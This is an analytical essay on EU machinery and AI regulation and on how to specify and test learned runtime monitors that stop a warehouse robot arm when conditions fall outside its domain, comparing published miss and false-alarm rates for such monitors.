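The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems, including some safety components of machines. Manufacturers would have had to comply with these requirements directly, in addition to the Machinery Regulation. But on 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex for which most of the act does not apply directly.

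In exchange, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It must do so by adopting delegated acts, a form of legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

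The legislators justified the change by saying that the two laws might overlap and that machinery needed a simpler framework suited to the sector. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that the change should spare manufacturers separate assessments of an AI component and the machine containing it. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the change as a short-notice amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

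Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the Omnibus leaves workers' protection uncertain. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards, and that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The Omnibus preamble supports the latter point by listing three provisions that let manufacturers combine the AI Act's procedures with their existing ones.

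The objection is weaker on timing because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Even without the move, machinery would not have been subject to them before then. The unions' forklift example also depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require the means to record the braking system's safety decisions only if the system counts as self-evolving. If a fixed network does not count, the example fairly describes what could happen.

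The same word may also determine who has to meet the new requirements in 2028, which will apply to AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. These are generally safety components in products that need third-party assessment. A fixed monitor in a robot that its manufacturer may assess alone could therefore be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the new requirements. The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety function to a component's intended purpose of preventing or mitigating risks, and its preamble excludes systems intended only for convenience or better performance. But a component is still a safety component if its failure endangers people, so a monitor that a worker depended on for safety would still qualify even if it were called a productivity tool.

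### What an assessor can check

In December 2026, no harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation covered AI. The Commission was reviewing about 670 existing standards so that manufacturers could keep using them, and planned to add restrictions to those that did not cover new requirements, such as the ones on AI. A standard might then give a presumption of conformity for the monitor's stop circuit but not for its feature network.

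Until such standards exist, the European Union allows manufacturers to rely on harmonised standards for the AI Act. The first of these, EN 18286, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. IBF Solutions explains that it covers the quality management systems of AI providers. An assessor could use it to check whether the monitor's developers control their data and document their changes, but not to find out how many film-wrapped cartons the monitor misses. The presumption of conformity also covers only Annex III's requirements on high-risk AI, most of which the Commission still has to write.

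The notified bodies had planned to check machinery against the AI Act's high-risk requirements. A sheet that the expert group endorsed in November 2025 entitles them to do so, but it relies on an article that no longer applies to machinery. They can still use those requirements as a guide to what the Commission will adopt.

The assessor therefore has to start from Annex III itself and ask for evidence on each requirement. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers to base the risk assessment on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, on the state of science and technology. For the warehouse monitor, this would mean applying the hardware calculation and software requirements of ISO 13849-1, the methods in TR 5469 and, once it is available, TS 22440. The manufacturer would also need test results for the hazards in the risk assessment. An older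 certificate remains valid until it expires, but a product subject to the new AI requirements needs a supplementary certificate, which can cover the AI alone.

None of these documents specifies an acceptable miss rate for a monitor. One notified body might accept a monitor that misses 1% of film-wrapped cartons, while another might refuse it because the warehouse handles hundreds of such cartons a day.

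## Defining "outside the domain" as a testable requirement

A manufacturer and an assessor have to agree on what counts as a miss before they can agree on a maximum miss rate. This is easy for a light curtain, because an object either interrupts the beams or doesn't. But the warehouse monitor has to act when conditions are "outside the domain", and engineers use that phrase to mean three different things.

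### Three meanings of "outside"

A monitor might have to detect:

- **conditions outside the stated operational domain**, such as a wet floor when the developers validated the robot only on dry ones;
- **inputs unlike the training data**, such as a carton in a colour that none of the recordings contain;
- **inputs on which the policy will err**, whether or not anything about them is unusual.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, shows how these overlap in a diagram of nested regions. The largest region, W, is everything the system could meet in the real world. W contains C, the operational domain, and C contains M, the part of the domain that the trained model covers. Part of C falls outside M when developers collect too little data or faulty data. M also contains patches,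 labelled B, where the model errs because of its structure or training.

The review's example is a traffic sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside C. A rare European sign with few training pictures is inside C but outside M. A sign that the model failed to learn because the developers tuned it for the best overall score is in B. The review calls all three signs "out-of-distribution". That term is too loose for a requirement, because a tester would need different pictures for each case.

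Four scenes in the warehouse show why the distinction matters.

| Scene | Outside the operational domain? | Unlike the training data? | Does the policy err? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aisle where untrained visitors collect orders | Yes | No | Perhaps not |
| A listed carton in a new colour | No | Yes | No |
| An ordinary carton whose edge the policy confuses with a shadow | No | No | Yes |
| A film-wrapped carton of an unlisted type | Yes | Yes | Yes |

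The visitors' aisle has the same racks, cartons and lamps as the others, so its pictures get a low novelty score. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a car may drive only in Munich and a standard learned detector is unlikely to distinguish pictures of Munich from those of other German cities. A position sensor would immediately show whether the car was in Munich. The York diagram cannot represent the visitors' aisle, because M lies entirely inside C in that diagram.

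The new colour causes the opposite problem, because the monitor may stop the robot even though the policy would have picked the carton correctly. Hodge and colleagues describe a ground robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. It should work equally well under black ceilings, but methods based on neural networks often become very uncertain there. Whether the new colour is outside the operational domain depends on how the developers defined that domain. If they listed cartons by size and weight, the new colour is inside it.

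The shadow belongs in region B because the robot is in a permitted aisle with a listed carton, and the recordings contain hundreds of similar shadows. A perfect domain check and a perfect novelty detector would both let the arm continue.

### The case for detecting errors instead

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should design monitors to catch a model's errors rather than to detect unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs matter because a model is more likely to err on them, so the paper proposed judging monitors by how many errors they catch. It defined a model's scope as the inputs on which the model is correct, and called all other inputs out-of-model-scope.

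The paper also objected that the limit of the training distribution is arbitrary. When test pictures were brightened by a certain amount, a network's accuracy fell by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of them correctly. It is unclear whether such pictures are in or out of distribution, but anyone with the labels can check whether the network classified them correctly.

Guérin and colleagues paired each of three common image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar pictures, and tested two network architectures on all 27 pairings. Some sets showed new kinds of object. Others contained familiar pictures that the experimenters had brightened, blurred or pixelated, or had altered to deceive the network.

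The experimenters knew which pictures were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector. In most experiments with new kinds of object, this detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and it did worse with the altered pictures. The paper also compared six real monitors. Outside-the-Box was clearly the best at catching errors, but its advantage did not show in the scores for detecting unfamiliar pictures.

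The 7% depends on the mix of pictures in the tests. A network cannot correctly name an object that is not among its classes, so the perfect detector catches all those errors and misses only errors on familiar pictures. Unfamiliar scenes would be much rarer in a warehouse. If one pick in 1,000 involves something unfamiliar that the policy gets wrong, and the policy also errs in 1% of familiar picks, a perfect novelty detector would miss about 10 of every 11 errors. Most of the missed errors might be harmless, such as a failed grip, but detecting novelty can be a very different task from detecting errors.

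### Three kinds of monitor on a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, treat the three meanings as separate threats and assign a kind of monitor to each:

- **Domain monitors** check sensor data against written rules before the model runs.
- **Out-of-distribution monitors** compare the input with the training data, without using anything the model computes.
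- **Out-of-model-scope monitors** look for signs of error in the model's internal features or outputs.

Under this taxonomy, a warehouse monitor that computes Mahalanobis distance on the policy's own features is an out-of-model-scope monitor, although most papers would call it an out-of-distribution detector. The paper concludes that engineers should assess such a monitor by whether the model was wrong. That is sensible, but the requirement still has to state what the customer needs the monitor to detect, because the type of signal does not determine this.

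The paper applies the taxonomy to a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The network's operational domain has four conditions: distinctive runway markings, a position in the approach path of exactly one runway, an unobstructed view and clear daylight. Six ranges define the approach path, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle of up to 10° either way. Dario and colleagues found that 36% of the 12,212 training pictures were outside these ranges, and therefore outside the operational domain even though they were in the training set. The researchers removed these pictures before training the network.

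They then tested a simple monitor of each kind on 2,212 pictures. The domain monitor checked the six ranges, and the out-of-distribution monitor checked brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of complexity) and the amount of edges. The out-of-model-scope monitor checked whether the network's internal features resembled those from correct detections. The table gives percentages of all pictures, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

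| Monitor | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together, the three monitors stopped just under half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the pictures that the network had read correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this availability too low for a safety-critical system. Pairs of monitors achieved roughly the sum of their individual gains, but all three together achieved only about three quarters of the sum. The paper's description of the monitors as complementary, with combined gains close to the sum, therefore fits the pairs better than the full set.

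The network erred on 20.2% of all pictures, so a monitor that rejected pictures at random would score about 20% in the last column. The domain and out-of-distribution monitors did hardly better, so on this test, knowing that a picture was outside the approach path or had unusual brightness did little to predict whether the network would err.

The out-of-distribution monitor was more useful when the researchers degraded the pictures. With medium blur, the network was wrong on 42.1% of the pictures. The monitor stopped all of these errors, but only because it rejected every picture. The out-of-model-scope monitor stopped fewer than a quarter of them.

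A domain limit can predict errors much better if engineers choose it based on the model's weaknesses. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, flew a drone with a network that detects people on the ground. The network's domain was an altitude of 20 to 50 m, a speed of up to 10 m/s, a camera angle within 10° of vertical and a fenced area. The network detected 51% of the people over all flights, but 87% within the domain. The flights outside the domain included one at 80 m, where people are small in the picture, and two with the camera tilted by 45°.

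### Whether novelty can be specified

The three meanings lead to an argument against rating a novelty detector at all:

1. A safety function needs a specification that states when it must act.
2. Novelty is open-ended, so nobody can state in advance everything that would count as novel.
3. Nobody can therefore verify a novelty detector against a specification.

The open-ended wording occurs in practice. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that recognises pedestrians, lists the detection of "never-seen-before input" among the system's functions. In *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024), Haider, Roscher and colleagues support the second premise with the logical argument that no one can define specific unknown events in advance, because defining an event makes it known.

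Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested the Mahalanobis distance using only the features that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar pictures from the training data. This improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But in one network, the features that helped with one set made detection worse on two others. An engineer who does not know what kind of novelty to expect therefore cannot choose the best features for detecting it.

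Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable target, a false alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". But the detection rate is the proportion of a set of unfamiliar scenes that the monitor detects, so someone still has to choose which scenes belong in the set.

A specification does not have to list every case, and the argument goes too far if it means otherwise. Nobody can list everyone who might reach through a light curtain, but a test piece can represent them. Novelty has no such test piece, so the manufacturer would have to specify a criterion that a tester can check instead. There are at least three ways to do this. The figures in the sample requirements below are illustrative.

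### A finite list of triggering conditions

As under the rules for safety sensors, the manufacturer could list the conditions that must trigger a stop and claim nothing about any others:

> When the target carton or its neighbour is wrapped in clear, printed or torn film, the monitor shall command a stop at least 0.5 s before the gripper touches either carton. It shall do so in at least 99% of picks for each type of film.

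A tester can buy the film, wrap the cartons and count the stops. The deadline is as important as the percentage, and it may have to differ between conditions. Haider and colleagues simulated a robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. They changed one condition at a time and recorded every dangerous drop, meaning a fall to the floor or of more than 10 cm onto the table. They then replayed each of these attempts, freezing the arm earlier and earlier until the drop no longer occurred. On average, they had to freeze the arm about 10 time steps before the drop when the box started near the edge of the table, and about 19 when the box was twenty times its normal weight.

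Some conditions also need a reaction other than a stop. When the box was already moving, freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of 68 dangerous drops, so a manufacturer who put moving boxes on the list would have to specify a different reaction.

The requirement does not cover anything missing from the list. If a supplier starts tying cartons together with string, the monitor may miss all of them and still comply. The requirement also omits the visitors' aisle and the misread shadow. The manufacturer could not honestly advertise such a monitor as protection against unfamiliar situations.

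### A limit on undetected policy errors

Guérin and colleagues' proposal suggests a requirement on errors, whatever their cause:

> In picks that represent the site's normal mix of cartons, lighting and staffing, the arm shall move a neighbouring carton more than 2 cm without a prior stop command in no more than one pick in 10,000.

The requirement defines an error by its physical result, so it covers the misread shadow and does not penalise the monitor for ignoring a harmless new colour. It also avoids the need to compare a robot's command with a correct action, which Haider and colleagues point out usually does not exist. Image classification does not have this problem because a picture has a correct label.

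The manufacturer has to choose that result carefully. In the simulation, the arm delivered the heavy box to its target in 82 of 100 attempts but dropped it dangerously in 30, so at least 12 attempts were both successful and dangerous. A requirement based only on failed deliveries would have missed those attempts.

The limit applies to the policy and the monitor together. If the policy moves a neighbouring carton once in 500 picks, the monitor has to stop 95% of those movements. If a better policy moves one once in 20,000 picks, the robot meets the limit even with the monitor switched off. The manufacturer would have to repeat the test after retraining the policy, because the retrained policy makes errors on different inputs. This removes much of the benefit of putting the safety requirement on the monitor and leaving the policy unrated.

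One in 10,000 is also a weak limit. At 60 picks an hour, it allows 0.006 undetected errors per hour. If all of them were dangerous, that would be 6,000 times the upper limit for PL d, and reaching PL d would require a limit of one in 60 million picks.

More seriously, the rate holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. If film-wrapped cartons arrive a month later, the measured rate no longer describes the site, and the requirement does not oblige the monitor to detect the change. The manufacturer wanted an out-of-domain monitor for this situation.

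### A permitted region

Instead of describing what is outside, the manufacturer could describe what is inside and stop the robot everywhere else. Cheng and colleagues express this as a relation between sets: the situations that the detector accepts must be a subset of the operational domain that people have specified. A single accepted situation outside the domain is then a violation. For the warehouse:

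> The arm shall move only while the robot is in aisles 1 to 6, the light is between 200 and 1,000 lux, the barcode belongs to a listed carton type and the carton's measured size is within 1 cm of the listed size. If any of these conditions is false, or the robot cannot determine whether it is true, the monitor shall command a stop within 0.2 s.

This reverses the burden of proof. The robot stops for the string-tied bundle because the bundle is the wrong size, even though nobody thought of string. It stops for the visitors' aisle because of where the aisle is. It does not stop for the new colour because the requirement does not mention colour.

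Most of the checks are ordinary rules, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify monitors of this kind. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives as a reason that engineers can trace a monitor back to its specification if they derive it from a formally specified property. Cheng and colleagues suggest a way to look for violations in road traffic, in which a manufacturer first sells the sensors as part of a driver assistance system, which owners use in all kinds of conditions, and later checks whether the detector rejects the recordings from outside the narrower domain. A warehouse operator could similarly have people drive the robot through the whole building with its arm locked.

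The rule's weakness is in how it represents the physical world. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a monitor is valid only if the representations that turn physical states into symbols are correct. Clear film is thin and a scanner can read a barcode through it, so two listed cartons wrapped tightly together might each pass the size check. The arm would then drag the second carton off the shelf.

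The manufacturer could add a rule that the camera must show only listed cartons without wrapping. Enforcing this rule would require a component that recognises wrapping. That component would probably be learned, so it too could receive inputs outside its domain. Hodge and colleagues consider it impossible to specify an open environment fully at design time. A region defined only by conditions that simple sensors can measure will therefore include some scenes that the developers never validated.

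The misread shadow also remains, because it lies within the region. Cheng and colleagues address such errors with a separate condition that the model's error rate must stay below a set limit among the situations the detector accepts. Testers can check this condition independently of whether the detector stays within the domain.

The manufacturer could therefore combine the requirements. The permitted region would set the outer limit, the list would cover known hazards that simple sensors cannot recognise, and an error limit would cover what remains. European aviation guidance also includes more than one kind of check. Torens and colleagues quote an objective that inputs must be monitored for both range and distribution.

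Even the three requirements combined leave a gap. Suppose a supplier joins two listed cartons with a strip of clear glue. Their sizes and barcodes are correct, glue is not on the list, and the test that established the error rate included no glued cartons. The novelty score might rise above its threshold and stop the arm, but the monitor would meet all three requirements even if the arm kept moving.

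## How well learned monitors detect in published tests

If a manufacturer promises that the monitor will stop the arm in 99% of picks with film-wrapped cartons, an assessor will want to know whether comparable monitors have come close. Researchers have tested many such monitors on pictures, in simulation and on real robot arms. The results vary widely, and readers often have to calculate the miss rate from other figures.

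### Safety gained, hazard left and work lost

In 2022, some of the researchers who wanted monitors to detect errors instead of novelty also proposed a way to measure the benefit. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, compare a learned component working alone, the same component with a monitor, and an imaginary component that never errs. Each receives a safety score *S* and a mission score *M* on every test case. Averaged over all cases,

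safety gain = *S*(monitored) − *S*(alone),

residual hazard = *S*(perfect) − *S*(monitored),

availability cost = *M*(alone) − *M*(monitored).

The first two measures add up to the hazard of the component without the monitor. If all errors count equally and every alarm makes the situation safe, the residual hazard divided by the share of errors is the miss rate. The availability cost divided by the share of correct results is the false-alarm rate.

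One experiment used a network that names objects in small pictures, with altered brightness as the disturbance. A monitor based on an autoencoder had a safety gain of 0.184, a residual hazard of 0.140 and an availability cost of 0.304. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate of 32.4%. The monitor missed 43% of these errors and rejected 45% of the correct results. A second monitor, which used the network's own features, missed 77% of the errors and rejected 23% of the correct results. That is no better than chance, because the two rates also add up to 100% for a monitor that rejects pictures at random.

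A monitor's measured performance can depend more on what is counted than on which monitor is used. In another experiment, a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out between parked cars while smoke, glare or sensor faults degraded the camera images. The monitor missed 24% of the pedestrian detector's errors when they were counted image by image. It did much worse at preventing collisions. About eight of the 53 runs ended in a collision without the monitor, and the monitor prevented only half of those. It also cut availability by 80%. The loss of availability is somewhat overstated because each run ended the first time the car braked, and the safety benefit is overstated because the simulated car stopped instantly.

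A false alarm can also reduce safety, as in a test with a drone choosing an emergency landing site. The monitor failed to reject about 20% of the dangerous sites. But when the researchers scored the site where the drone landed, two thirds of the original hazard remained, partly because the monitor had rejected good sites when there was no other safe option.

### Why AUROC does not give a miss rate

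Many papers summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots detections against false alarms as the threshold varies over its whole range. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

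AUROC is useful for comparing detectors before engineers choose a threshold. But the robot uses a single threshold, and monitors with the same AUROC can have very different miss rates there. Suppose monitor A's scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes are normally distributed with equal spread, and the mean for unfamiliar scenes is 2.33 standard deviations higher. Monitor B scores 90% of unfamiliar scenes above all familiar ones and cannot distinguish the other 10% from familiar scenes. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. If the engineers accept false alarms on 5% of familiar scenes, A misses 25% of unfamiliar scenes and B misses about 10%. If they accept false alarms on only 0.1%, A misses 78% and B still misses about 10%.

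The second threshold is closer to what a working robot needs, because even one false alarm per thousand frames would stop the warehouse robot far too often. Monitor B looks much better at that threshold, unless the 10% it cannot distinguish are the film-wrapped cartons.

### A benchmark of novelty detectors

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on 79 data sets. The first monitor reconstructs the picture, the second (Outside-the-Box) checks whether activations inside the network stay within the region seen in training, and the third (ODIN) uses the network's confidence in its answer. The disturbances were new kinds of object, noise, severe sensor faults, changes such as fog and snow, and pictures altered to make the network misclassify them. They set the thresholds using only familiar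 pictures, as a manufacturer would have to if it did not know which disturbances to expect.

They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. With German traffic signs as the familiar pictures and Belgian signs as the new ones, the miss and false-alarm rates added up to 99% for the first and third monitors and 72% for Outside-the-Box. Results varied widely between tests, however. For German signs in heavy snow, the reconstruction monitor's rates added up to only 29%, but in heavy fog they added up to 122%, which is worse than guessing. An assessor who had seen only the snow test would have greatly overestimated the monitor.

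The individual miss rates need care because the miss and false-alarm columns may be swapped in some of the tests. On one collection of pictures, ODIN's published miss rate is exactly 81% for snow, fog, rotation and deceptive alterations, while its false-alarm rate varies between 8% and 32%. Only the disturbance changed between these tests, while the familiar pictures and the threshold stayed the same, so the false-alarm rate should be constant and the miss rate should vary. A swap would not affect the sums of the two rates or the comparison with guessing.

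The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. Its network had only about 100,000 parameters, and Outside-the-Box later came first in the 2022 comparison, which ranked six monitors by the errors they catch. The field has since grown enough to be surveyed in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025). But the difference between the benchmark's results for snow and fog is still a reason to ask for separate results for each condition.

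### Monitors trained on known disturbances

Developers can get much better figures if they know which disturbances to expect. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a monitor at the University of York to predict how badly a road-sign classifier would perform. They took 4,110 pictures of speed limit signs and added five levels of haze and five of blur in every combination, giving 25 degraded sets. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each set and labelled every picture in it as suitable for normal driving if accuracy was at least 70%, for reduced speed if it was between 40% and 70%, and for a stop if it was below 40%.

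A second network learned to assign these labels from the pictures alone and was right on 92% of 20,550 test pictures. Only three of the 25 sets, or 12% of the pictures, called for a stop. The monitor could therefore have missed anywhere from none to two thirds of the necessary stops, depending on how many of its mistakes were on those pictures.

The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers degraded the pictures before dividing them at random into training and test data. Almost every sign in the test therefore also appeared in training with a different amount of haze or blur. The labels apply to whole sets, and a set can be labelled as normal driving even when the classifier misreads 29% of its signs. The monitor can therefore classify the conditions correctly and raise no alarm while the car misreads a particular sign.

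*Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025) presents an image-quality monitor for agricultural machines. The monitor classifies each picture as safe or unsafe for the perception system. Its accuracy was between 97.6% and 98.9% on 1,592 pictures that were clear, dirty, foggy, covered in raindrops or over-exposed.

The miss rate here also depends on the share of pictures that are unsafe. If every mistake was a miss, an accuracy of 97.6% would mean a miss rate of 4.8% if half the pictures were unsafe, and 24% if a tenth were. Even a perfect image-quality monitor would be of limited use against the film-wrapped carton, which can appear in a sharp, well-lit picture. On the warehouse robot, such a monitor could enforce one condition of the permitted region, that the camera has a clear view.

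### Detecting the failures of robot policies

The tests closest to the warehouse robot use learned policies that control robot arms. Since 2025, many have used vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitors in these tests are designed to detect failure at the task, but a failed run may be harmless and a successful one may be dangerous.

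*SAFE* (2025) trained a small network to detect failures from a VLA's internal features, using successful and failed runs and keeping some tasks out of training. Averaged over four simulated set-ups, one version had an AUROC of 0.81 on the tasks used in training and 0.78 on the new ones. The AUROC of a comparison detector that used Mahalanobis distances to earlier successes and failures fell from 0.80 to 0.67, and in one set-up from 0.88 to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.78 would mean missing about 71% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

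*SAFE* sets its threshold from successful runs, using a statistical method that limits false alarms but not missed failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a guarantee on detection would also require failed runs.

A later study tested the same detector under harder conditions. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. They reported the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected (recall) with the share of alarms that were correct (precision):

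F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On a real robot arm running the π0 policy, the detector's F1 score averaged 0.41 over nine thresholds. Labeling every run a failure would score 0.73, because about 58% of the runs failed. A detector with an F1 score of 0.41 at a single threshold would miss between 68% and 74% of failures, provided that its alarms were at least as accurate as chance.

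The researchers then included disturbed runs when they trained the detector and set its threshold. This raised the score to 0.54, still below the rule's. With a second policy on the real arm, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the rule's 0.77. The comparison with the rule is harsh, since a robot that always stops is useless, and the original detector did beat the rule in simulation. With π0, the detector had only 44 real runs to learn from, but a manufacturer who tested a new robot at one site might not have many more.

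*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful figures for a safety claim because it reports detections at a fixed threshold. The researchers built their detector without using any failed runs. It combines two scores and raises an alarm if either one crosses its threshold. The first score is the Mahalanobis distance on the features just before the policy's output, much like the warehouse monitor's score. The second compares successive plans. A VLA typically plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so the old and new plans overlap, and persistent disagreement between them suggests a problem.

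In one published test, two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, each performed six tasks on a real robot, with about 80 runs per task. Each threshold was set from 20 successful runs, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. With X-VLA, the combined detector missed none of the failures on a kitchen task and 4% of those on a task with cups. With π0.5, it missed 67% of the failures on a task with a mixer. False alarms occurred in 0% to 33% of successful runs.

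The Mahalanobis distance alone was far less dependable. On the kitchen task, it missed none of the failures with X-VLA but 99% of them with π0.5. On a task with blocks, its area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was a respectable 0.83 with X-VLA, but it missed 93% of failures at the chosen threshold. Seligmann and colleagues explain that one unusual run among the 20 can raise the threshold considerably. The warehouse engineers would run the same risk if they set their threshold from a few quiet shifts.

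The test counts an alarm as a detection at any time before the run ends, even if the object has already fallen, so the miss rates look better than they would for a safety function. The detector can also miss failures in which the policy behaves consistently, for example when it confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues write that safety-critical use, especially around people, cannot depend on the detector alone.

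The most recent work still relies partly on measures that don't determine the miss rate. *FailureSpot* (2026) has a demanding design that uses three tasks for development and keeps 350 runs of seven other tasks for testing. Its measures include AUROC and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. A balanced accuracy of 80% could mean that the detector misses 20% of failures and stops 20% of successful runs, or that it misses 40% of failures and stops no successful runs.

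### The miss rates side by side

The table collects these results. Where a paper gives only an accuracy or an F1 score, the table lists the miss rate as the range worked out above.

| Monitor and source | Kind of novelty | Seen in development? | Threshold | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, Guerin and colleagues | Changed brightness | No | Rejects 30% of training pictures | 43% of errors | 45% |
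| Contrast and plausibility checks, Guerin and colleagues | Camera disturbances in simulation | Partly anticipated | Fixed contrast limit | 50% of accidents | Availability down 80% |
| Outside-the-Box, Ferreira and colleagues | Belgian road signs | No | Set on familiar pictures | 11% as published | 61% as published |
| York monitor, Vardal and colleagues | Haze and blur | Yes | Classifier accuracy below 40% | 0–67% of stops | Not determined by accuracy |
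| Image-quality monitor, Lee and colleagues | Dirt, fog, raindrops, over-exposure | Types named in advance | Minimum performance for safe operation | 0–4.8% if half the pictures are unsafe | Not determined by accuracy |
| *SAFE* | New tasks in simulation | No | None (AUROC of 0.78) | Not determined by AUROC | Not determined by AUROC |
| *SAFE* detector with π0, retested by Rajaprakash and colleagues | Clutter, lighting, new objects, new wording | No | Average of nine | About 68–74% | Not determined by F1 |
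| *VLA-FAIL*, real robot | Failures on trained tasks | Tasks yes, failures no | From 20 successful runs | 0–67% | 0–33% |
| *VLA-FAIL*, simulation | Disturbed versions of known tasks | No | From successful runs | 1–26% | 6–14% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the monitors had to detect different things. No row shows a low miss rate at a fixed threshold across all the conditions tested. The 4% miss rate on the cups task is good, but if one hazardous novelty occurred per shift and every miss were dangerous, the dangerous failure rate would still be 5,000 times the upper limit for PL d.

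### From tested to untested conditions

A monitor can reduce risk considerably even if it falls far short of a performance level. One that misses 4% of failures prevents the other 96% if its alarms come in time, and a designer may reasonably install it on that evidence. The evidence applies only to the policy, tasks and threshold tested. Guerin and colleagues warn that the same monitoring method may perform differently with another model or application, and the kitchen results with X-VLA and π0.5 support this.

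It is harder to get from these results to a miss rate for everything the robot may meet. Suppose that condition *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of hazardous novelties and that the monitor misses a fraction *m*ᵢ of them. If *w*ᵤ and *m*ᵤ are the corresponding figures for all the conditions that nobody tested, the overall miss rate is

*m* = Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ + *w*ᵤ*m*ᵤ.

For example, film might account for 60% of hazardous novelties in the warehouse, with a miss rate of 2%, and poor lighting for 35%, with a miss rate of 5%. The remaining 5% are things nobody tested. The overall miss rate is then anywhere between 3% and 8%. Testing another thousand film-wrapped cartons would make the 2% more precise but would not narrow that range. The 5% is itself a guess, because the engineers don't know how often untested novelties will occur.

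Researchers can estimate how a monitor handles surprises by keeping whole tasks or disturbances out of development, as *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* do. This is much better evidence than a test on familiar types of haze, but it gives a detection rate for future surprises only if they resemble the withheld ones, as if both were drawn at random from the same set. In its simulated tests, *SAFE* took the withheld tasks from the same public benchmarks as the training tasks, but surprises in a warehouse do not come from a benchmark. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge similarly that their method may detect less well under disturbances unlike those they collected.

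The warehouse engineers could still use the approach by developing the monitor without any pictures of film and then testing it on film-wrapped cartons. A low miss rate would be some evidence that the monitor also detects other transparent packaging, but only weak evidence that it detects cartons tied together with string, which change the picture differently.

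## How much testing a numerical claim would need

One detector tested on a real robot missed none of the failures in about 80 runs of a kitchen task. Even if all 80 runs had been failures, a detector that misses 3.7% of failures would have about a one in twenty chance of catching them all. The result therefore cannot support a claim that the detector misses much less than 4% of failures, and a performance level requires a far smaller miss probability.

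### The failure-free test rule

Suppose that a monitor misses each hazardous novelty with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then detects *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence choose *n* so that a monitor exactly at the limit would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. For 99% confidence, the number is 4.6/*p*.

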